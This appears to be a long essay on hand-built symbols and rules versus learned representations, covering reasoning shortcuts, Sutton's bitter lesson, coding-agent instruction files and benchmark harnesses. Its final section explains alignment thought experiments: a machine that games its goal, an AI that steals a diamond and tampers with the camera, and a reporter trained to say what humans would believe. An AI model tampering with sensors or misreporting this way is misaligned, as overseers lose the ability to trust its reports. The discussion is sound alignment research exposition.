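| Labels for actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Labelling the symbols raised the symbol score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. A developer who chose a system by its actions alone would therefore pick the one with worse symbols. Even with labels, the symbols were far from reliable, partly because people had often wrongly marked the symbols that justify a left turn as absent.

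The mistake matters most when the rules change. Suppose a network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car stops for both under the ordinary rule, so no test of its driving reveals the error. The same network is then used in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows the ambulance to cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is in the way, the network detects only a red light, and the ambulance drives on. This case is hypothetical, but it requires only a network that confuses two symbols and a new rule that treats them differently.

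Explanations and formal proofs would be misleading too. The car's explanation would be that it had stopped for a red light, when there was only a pedestrian. An engineer might also prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true. This proof could be valid without showing that the car always stops for real pedestrians, just as a Lean proof can be valid but rely on a faulty definition.

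According to Marconato and colleagues, a shortcut in a neuro-symbolic system does no harm if the task stays the same and users need only accurate answers that obey the rules. Such a system can therefore work well in the setting it was built for and still be brittle when developers reuse its parts.

### Finding shortcuts in advance

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks for measuring the problem. For most of the tasks, software can generate test cases unlike the training data, which reveal the errors that shortcuts cause. The collection also includes countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before a network is trained by turning the condition on α into a logical formula and counting its solutions. Using these tools, Bortolotti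 and colleagues found that both neuro-symbolic systems and ordinary neural networks were still far from learning reliable symbols.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a task has any shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies when a set of rules allows them and how much computation it takes to find out. One useful check is whether swapping two values turns one acceptable reading into another, as swapping 0 and 1 did. If it does, the task has a shortcut, but a task may still have another kind of shortcut even if it doesn't.

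Developers can also try to make a system uncertain about doubtful symbols. For the input 1, 0, both the correct reading (1, 0) and the swapped reading (0, 1) give the right answer, so an uncertain system should give each a probability of 50%. But many systems treat the digits as independent. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, all four possible readings get a probability of 25%, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which give the wrong answer. Such a system can't divide its probability between the two readings that give the right answer without also giving some to the readings that don't.

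A method called BEARS avoids this by training several networks and rewarding them for finding different readings. If the networks all agree on green lights but not on pedestrians, developers know which symbol to distrust and which pictures to label. Groups of five to ten networks were enough in practice. The method reveals shortcuts but doesn't remove them, and people must still supply the labels.

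*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints together in a single matrix. It finds that shortcuts depend not just on the choice of rules but also, to a large extent, on how developers connect them to the network. This fits the earlier results, in which the same labels helped one system and not another.

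### When a model supplies the symbols or the rules

Developers could use a large pretrained model to label the symbols, which might make much of this unnecessary. A model trained on vast numbers of captioned pictures has probably already learned to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. Marconato and colleagues consider this approach plausible but urge caution, because studies from 2025 found that such models could fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Wrong labels would then enter the training data.

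A system that learns its rules as well as its symbols has more ways to go wrong. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. A system could learn to report 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, and then subtract the second from the first:

| First digit | Second digit | Is the sum odd? | What the system computes |
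|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | no (0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| odd | odd | no (0) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| odd | even | yes (1) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| even | odd (missing from training) | yes (1) | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The system recognises odd and even digits perfectly, but it has learned the wrong rule. A hand-written rule would have given the right answer in the last row, which is a good argument for writing rules by hand wherever people know them. Labelling the symbols would not reliably fix the learned rule, because the rule can still be wrong when the symbols are correct.

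Language models can produce a similar fault when they write the symbolic part themselves. In 2025, Stein and colleagues prompted models to supply both the symbols and a program to reason over them, and found that the models sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols that still led to accurate answers. Marconato and colleagues compare these "symbol hallucinations" to reasoning shortcuts, though the cause is different because there is no fixed set of rules.

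Planning models could fail in the same way. A planning model lists the actions a robot can take, with their preconditions and effects. Suppose a language model reads a warehouse manual and writes:

lift(x): requires clear(x); results in holding(x)

The manual also requires a padded gripper for glass, but the language model omits this. The formula is well formed, the planning program finds plans, and every test with cardboard boxes succeeds. If the language model had instead added a requirement not in the manual, the program might have found no plan, and somebody would have looked for the reason.

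Software can catch badly formed formulas and tasks with no solution. But somebody who knows the warehouse has to read the model, or think of testing it with glass, to find a missing precondition. A formal specification needs the same kind of review, as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem without the word "positive" showed. A language model can therefore save much of the work of writing models and specifications, but less of the work of checking them.

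### Are facts inside a language model more robust?

Developers could also leave out the hand-written part and rely on what a language model has learned. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity often differs between true and false statements, so a simple classifier can tell them apart. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference survives superficial changes to the wording.

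They took statements and question-answer pairs from four collections and altered them by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They then measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones in ten models. Two methods trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, and the third prompted the model to say whether the statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

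The score was the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The scores fell as the wording became less like the model's training data. Haller and colleagues both trained and tested the classifiers on altered statements, so the classifiers' unfamiliarity with the style can't alone explain the fall.

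The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a good test score does not guarantee robust knowledge. It was much smaller in some subjects, such as sociology, than in world history. Translation caused more damage than its effect on the model's predictions would suggest, while negation did little harm to one of the classifiers. With that classifier, the decline was steepest for the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, and very small for a model with 4 billion.

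These results are weaker evidence about ordinary rewording, because Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. A typing error in a place name can also remove information that a reader needs, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than today's best, so the size of the effect may well be different now.

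Hand-written rules have almost the opposite weakness. The wording of a doctor's notes did not affect the Boston hospital's thyroid alert, but a new drug code disabled it completely for new patients. By contrast, the language models' ability to separate true from false declined gradually.

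## Does hand-built structure help or hinder as computing power and models grow?

A hand-written rule can lose its value while it is still correct, because language models improve every few months and newer systems may do just as well without it. Rich Sutton (not the Sutton who studied the diagnosis of abdominal pain) thinks this has happened throughout the history of AI. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with rewards.

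### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

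Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. Far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, but researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never get faster. Under that assumption, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

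One of Sutton's examples is a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Entrants that used statistical methods and much more computation beat those that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods that let a program make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

Sutton predicts that learning will overtake built-in knowledge even when that knowledge stays true. MYCIN's advice on clindamycin, by contrast, went wrong because bacteria changed. Sutton's second observation, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, seems too strong, because Cyc's general knowledge gave it no measurable advantage in Project Halo.

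### What people still build in

Rodney Brooks, who had built robots without a central model, disagreed the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that the networks behind the great successes in image recognition have built into them the human idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. These convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights. For a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, a layer that connected every pixel to every point of an output of the same size would need 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million, and would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

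Brooks also describes a network that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Developers could teach a network the same thing with enough labelled pictures, but Brooks calls this "sleight of hand" because people then put their knowledge into the labels instead of the program. His other objections mostly concern resources. He thought that computing power was no longer growing fast enough and that only very large companies could afford the training. He wanted researchers to compare the total resources each method needs, including human ingenuity.

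The objection about cost has held up less well than the one about convolution. Large companies did pay for far more computation, and the results kept improving. But in his essay, Sutton writes that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", yet he lists symmetries among the things that people should not build in. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested that good structure should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, a demanding standard that chess programs didn't meet.

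### Chess

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov by massive search. The program also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead, recognised about 8,000 patterns, and its builders set most of their values by hand. In outline, such a function is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

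Suppose White is a knight ahead (+3) but has weak pawns (−0.3) and an exposed king (−0.8). The total is +1.9, so the program scores the position in White's favor. An exposed king matters much less once the queens are gone, so a fixed −0.8 is wrong in many positions. To handle this, Stockfish, which became the strongest freely available program, gave most features two values, one for the middle of the game and one for the end, and blended them as pieces left the board. Its developers improved these values for years by running thousands of test games for each proposed change.

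In 2018 Google DeepMind published results for AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but made up for this by judging them better. Generating its training games required thousands of specialised chips.

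That match compared two very different programs on different hardware. A cleaner test came in August 2020, when Stockfish's developers replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network and kept the rest of the program. In 60,000 fast games against the old version, the new one won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. It scored 63% of the available points. Chess players express such differences in Elo points, where a lead of d points gives an expected score of:

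1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points. For a while Stockfish still used the hand-written evaluation in lopsided positions, where the winner was seldom in doubt. The developers deleted it in 2023, and version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first to rely on neural networks alone. Since the old code by then handled only these positions, removing it can't have weakened the engine much.

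This is almost exactly the history Sutton described, except that the hand-written knowledge helped train its replacement. The first network learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored using its hand-written evaluation and a moderately deep search. Stockfish's search also still uses hand-written rules to determine which moves to examine first and which to skip. Developers keep testing these rules against alternatives, so they are likely to remove any that stop helping.

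### Molecules and symmetry

In chemistry, some built-in knowledge is exactly true. If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. For atomic positions x and any rotation R:

energy(Rx) = energy(x)

forces(Rx) = R × forces(x)

Engineers can design a network that satisfies these equations whatever its weights are. They can also train a plainer network on many randomly rotated copies of each molecule until it approximately satisfies the equations.

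The built-in version has a large advantage when data are scarce. In 2022 Simon Batzner and colleagues presented NequIP, a network of this kind that predicts the forces between atoms. It outperformed existing models while using up to a thousand times less training data.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, dropped some of its hand-built structure between versions. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, had a component whose results did not depend on how the protein was oriented. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, removed this component and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. It was much more accurate than specialised tools at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules such as drugs. Many other parts changed at the same time, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of removing the component, but AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can work without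 it.

Johann Brehmer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They trained networks of many sizes, with and without built-in symmetry, to predict how simulated rigid objects interact. The networks without it could learn as much from limited data if they trained on rotated copies for long enough. But the networks with built-in symmetry did better at every amount of computation tested.

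Whether that lead would last depends on how quickly each kind of network improves. Errors often fall as a power of the computation C. Here are two made-up curves:

error with built-in symmetry = 2 × C^(−0.4)

error without it = 4 × C^(−0.5)

At C = 1, the network with built-in symmetry has half the error of the plain network. The plain network improves faster, so their errors are equal at C = 1,024 and the plain network's is lower after that. Sutton's lesson predicts such a crossing. Brehmer and colleagues did not find one in the range they tested, and there may be none if the built-in law holds exactly. In practice, built-in symmetry can still perform worse because the calculations it requires often run less efficiently on standard chips, so the same budget allows less training.

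### Sutton on language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether these models were an example of the lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also put in enormous amounts of human knowledge, and that they improve as people add more of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where human knowledge helped only for a while.

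Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but that in every past case people had become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. The history of Go programs supports Sutton. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began by imitating games between people, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat it by 100 games to 0. Mathematics is evidence for Patel, since the models that now write difficult proofs began with human text and then learned from attempts at problems. Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics, where a program can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas in the physical world it has to discover them by acting.

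He has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating. This applies to a language model with fixed weights as much as to a knowledge base. Until models can update themselves continually, developers have to supply new or local knowledge separately, and they have mostly gone back to writing it down.

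### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits software using tools such as a search command and a test runner. Developers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project to tell agents how it is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow. This file is a hand-engineered representation in ordinary English. More than 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026.

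*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 138 new tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark based on popular projects. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with one that the agent had generated itself. On the 138 new tasks, they also tried the developers' file. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

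| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the agent | SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by the agent | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. With 138 tasks, a 2.4% gain is only about three more solved tasks per agent, so the study could easily have missed a small real benefit.

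The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. The project overview that most files contain didn't help. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one. This fits Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, because an agent can get an up-to-date list of the project's folders itself. But it can't discover by looking that the team has agreed to avoid a certain library. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only requirements of that kind.

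Their results cover one popular programming language that the models handled well, and agents that are now about a year old. They also measured only whether the code passed its tests, but many developers write these files to control style or security.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared giving two agents the whole file at the start with giving them a hint about where to look things up. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies under "null or conflicting" results. Khatri also cites an experiment that found savings in time and text but did not compare ways of supplying the file. The handbook recommends measuring the effect of such files and maintaining them like any other configuration. Its author admits that the heading of their own program for checking reviews gave the wrong number of rules, and that their guide to a library of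 skills contained three inconsistent counts.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or worked examples, that an agent can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and laboratory science. Contributors had to write general expertise into the skills, not the answer to a particular task. Each of 18 combinations of model and software attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

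The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Li and colleagues also report the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

(rate with skills − rate without) / (1 − rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in one set-up, the rate rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, so the skills removed 15.8/48.5, or about a third, of its failures.

The average probably overstates how much skills help in general, because the organisers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gains by field are more informative: 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think skills add most where the models' training covered the procedures poorly, which would also help explain why AGENTS.md files did so little for Python projects.

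Skills of moderate length added about 20 points, whereas comprehensive documentation added 0.7. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting work scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without any. Sometimes they failed to find what they had written, and sometimes they had confidently written something wrong. Human expertise therefore still made a large difference, at least for models from the first half of 2026.

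On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents succeeded less often when they had the skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four of the 54 attempts at a task, so some of these drops may be due to chance. But when Li and colleagues read the records, they found a recurring fault, which is a case of the qualification problem in plain-English instructions. A skill would prescribe a correct but laborious procedure without explaining when it was unnecessary, and the agent would abandon a simpler method that worked.

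### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The games connect to a model through software called a harness, which controls what the model can see, use and remember. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses ARC Prize results from November 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

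The adapted harness appears to contain only better memory. Hints about the games would have made the 100% score mean little. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference better memory made for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

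ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the adapted harness in the same terms and gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapted run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. With the standard harness, a little private reasoning gave worse results than none, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts its thoughts into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

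The adaptation contains nothing specific to puzzles, so it is the kind of general method that Sutton recommends. The standard harness's hand-built rule for deleting old moves did the harm. ARC Prize reasonably keeps that harness to compare all models through the same simple interface and see whether they can choose for themselves what to remember. But scores from the two harnesses aren't comparable. Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, compared with a listed score of 30.16%.

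GPT-6 Astra's notes are also relevant to the older argument about symbols, because it invented a compact notation for each game as it played. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds this "extraordinarily" vindicating after years of arguing for symbolic models of the world, though he adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

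Marcus has a point that symbols are useful, and so does Sutton that AI systems should find them without relying on their designers. Amarel had to choose the three digits for the river puzzle, whereas GPT-6 Astra chose its own symbols after exploring an unfamiliar game. It could also correct them when a prediction failed, while someone writing a fixed knowledge base can't make such corrections in advance. However, the games are a favourable setting because their rules are fixed and every move has a definite result.

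### Old instructions, new models

Instructions written for one model can hinder the next. OpenAI's August 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor's instructions told models to be thorough when gathering information. Older models had needed this encouragement, but GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor then softened the wording.

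Systematic evidence is harder to find. Li and colleagues ran the same skills on two pairs of successive models in the same software, OpenHands:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |

The newer Claude model gained less from the skills than the older one, as Sutton would expect, but the newer MiniMax model gained more. Both newer models did better with the skills than without. The older MiniMax model with skills beat the newer one without them, but lost that advantage when the newer one had them too.

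*SoK* (2026), a survey of skills for agents, reports that skills raised the average score on the benchmark's first version from 24.3% to 40.6%. The average without skills has since risen by almost ten points, while the gain from skills has stayed at about 16 points. The tasks and models both changed between versions, so this is only weak evidence that skills help better models as much as they helped earlier ones.

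These comparisons span months, rather than the decades Sutton had in mind. The skills also contain task procedures rather than corrections for one model's habits, and corrections like Cursor's seem likely to go out of date sooner. Li and colleagues suggest that every skill file should state its expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler fallback method, so that an agent can tell when to ignore the rest of the file.

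## What happens to goals written in a fixed vocabulary when an AI's picture of the world changes?

GPT-6 Astra could rewrite its notes on a puzzle game when a prediction failed. Suppose it had been given a goal that used the old notes' terms, such as collecting every object of type 6. If the new notes had no type 6, the goal would no longer refer to anything in the game. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis. A goal can fail in this way because the system's knowledge has improved.

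### A goal about carbon atoms

The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an unusually crisp definition, as the essay *ontology identification* points out, so a programmer could write the goal by hand:

diamond = the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects

Type 6 is the program's code for a carbon atom. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but nothing smaller, and the machine later learns more physics. Its new model describes matter as quantum fields, in which an atom is a pattern, not an item with a type code. The formula now gives 0 whatever the machine does, so a plan that fills a warehouse with diamonds scores the same as doing nothing. The Boston hospital's thyroid rule failed in much the same way when a drug code changed.

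A machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan could keep working but choose a plan that will almost certainly produce no diamond. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that matter consists of fields, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance that atoms are basic. An ordinary diamond factory would make 1,000 kg in either case, but the machine's goal counts diamond only if atoms are basic, so the factory's expected score is 0.001. A plan that would make 2,000 kg if atoms are basic and nothing otherwise scores 0.002, so the machine chooses it.

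The essay also considers a machine that can only form theories about worlds made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that imaginary computer, though it isn't obvious what it would do.

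Unlike any real machine, these machines have unlimited computing power. But a real machine would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

A person would repair the goal by redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. The essay calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known general formula for it. The repair can also raise questions that the old goal didn't settle. For example, someone has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, because it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The machine could ask its programmers, but only if its definition of "programmer" still works after the change of model.

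### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc (2011) tried to automate the repair in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses very simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets an observation that depends only on the new state. When the agent replaces its model, the states change but the possible actions and observations stay the same.

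The old goal gives a utility U(x) to each old state x. De Blanc's map φ gives, for each new state y, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

new utility of y = the sum of φ(x | y) × U(x) over all old states x

In his example, an agent can step left or right along a corridor and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in cell 4, at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

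The program has to work out for itself which cells match. It looks for a map φ from new cells to old ones, and a second map back, that let each model stand in for the other. One check goes like this, with the probabilities from de Blanc's best solution:

1. Start in new cell 2. The map translates this as old cell 2.
2. Step right in the old model, which leads to old cell 3.
3. Translate back. The second map gives new cell 3 a probability of 28% and new cell 4 a probability of 72%.
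4. Compare this with the new model, in which a step right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When the true result is certain and the translation gives it probability q, the penalty is −ln q, so here it is −ln 0.283 ≈ 1.26. A perfect translation has a penalty of 0. The program adds up the penalties for every cell and action in both directions, adds similar penalties for the observations, and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

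It does so by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps changes that lower the total. Different starting points led to different solutions, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best. The table shows the resulting map and what it does to his goal. The last column applies the same map to another goal, standing in old cell 3:

| New cell | Corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
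|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | old cell 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the answer is the one most people would choose: the agent should still stand at the right end.

### Where the choice of map is arbitrary

The other goal is less clear. Old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different cells. The map sends the agent to the cell next to the right end, which is the wrong place if the programmer chose cell 3 because it was three cells from the entrance. The old utilities don't record the reason for the choice, and the penalties measure only how well the two models predict each other.

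Two maps can even fit perfectly and give opposite goals. Here is a made-up case. A pedestal in a vault holds either a real diamond or a glass copy, and pressing a button swaps them. The camera can't tell them apart. The old model has a state called "real", with utility 1, and a state called "copy", with utility 0. The new model has states A and B, which the button also swaps:

| | Total penalty | Utility of A | Utility of B |
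|---|---|---|---|
| A is "real", B is "copy" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A is "copy", B is "real" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hill climbing would find one map or the other depending on where it started, so the machine would protect the glass half the time. De Blanc requires the map to ignore the states' names and use only their structure, so the label "real" can't help, just as names couldn't in Putnam's permutation argument. An instrument that measured hardness would break the tie, because the two states would then produce different observations.

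De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it would need too much computation for large models. A goal defined by what the sensors report would still apply after the model changes, because the reports keep the same form. He rejects this approach because the machine could then satisfy the goal by manipulating the sensors.

### A person's concepts and a machine's

Even an AI whose model of the world never changes may have to translate a goal from a person's model into its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. But these inferred things are part of the person's model, which may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

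If the machine uses the person's model, it will predict badly, but its own better model may contain nothing that matches what the person values. Wentworth asks which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to, and what it would mean for the concepts to correspond to those things.

Asking people for their preferences doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The machine could conclude that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the effects. Some actions may not fit people's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one.

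Language models make one part of this problem look easier. Today's leading systems get their goals from training and from instructions in English, not from a formula over carbon atoms, and a model that learned new physics could presumably work out that "diamond" still meant the same stones. But even if a system represents what people mean, its training may not have made it act or report accordingly.

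Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse that gap in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with another example of a diamond in a vault. An AI controls the vault's security equipment. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good pictures. Some of those actions might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, so the developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

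The intended reporter translates the predictor's concepts into human ones. The predictor might store what is at each position (x, y, z), while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The reporter would find the diamond's position and look up which description fits. But training could also produce a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video:

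| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays (training) | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| Clumsy theft (training) | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| Theft with expert tampering | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers on all the training cases, because people can label only the cases they understand. If the labels contain human mistakes, the imitating reporter fits those labels better than the other reporter does. The fault resembles a reasoning shortcut, but it is harder to fix because people can't supply the missing labels.

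Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer datasets and other training methods and describe a way each could fail. They reject a method if they can think of one plausible case where it goes wrong, so their analysis doesn't show how often the simple methods would fail in practice. They were optimistic about finding a better method.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Translating goals into a new vocabulary would be much easier if the structure of the world led different learners to the same concepts. Wentworth calls the idea that it does the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict how a gas will push a piston, you need its pressure, not the position of each molecule, so any efficient learner should arrive at something like pressure. The concept of a tree is another likely case, because examining one tree tells you about others, and even an alien could notice that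 pattern.

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about when such translation is possible. An example is a biased coin flipped thousands of times, with the flips divided into two large batches. Once you know the coin's bias, one batch gives you no further help in predicting the other. You can also estimate the bias well from either batch alone. Roughly, the theorem is that if one learner's concept can be estimated well from either part of the data alone, any other learner whose hidden variables account for the whole connection between the parts must have that concept in some form.

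The theorem doesn't establish which human concepts qualify. The concept of the real diamond in the vault doesn't qualify if only the stone itself shows that it is real, because nobody could then learn this from anything else in the room.

Experiments give mixed evidence. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that software could translate between the numerical codes that different models assign to texts, without learning from any matched pairs. The translated codes scored up to 0.92 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. This is impressive support for the hypothesis, but the models had all learned from human writing, so they may share concepts because people do.

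Keyon Vafa and colleagues found an exception in the same year. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very accurately, then trained it further to report the forces on the planets. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A network can therefore predict well without forming the concept physicists would expect. A goal about gravitational force would have had no reliable counterpart in this network.

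Earlier work had suggested that networks become more alike as they grow. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported that larger networks score as more similar partly because of how researchers measure similarity. After they corrected for this, the overall arrangement of concepts no longer converged much, but image models and text models still tended to place the same items close together.

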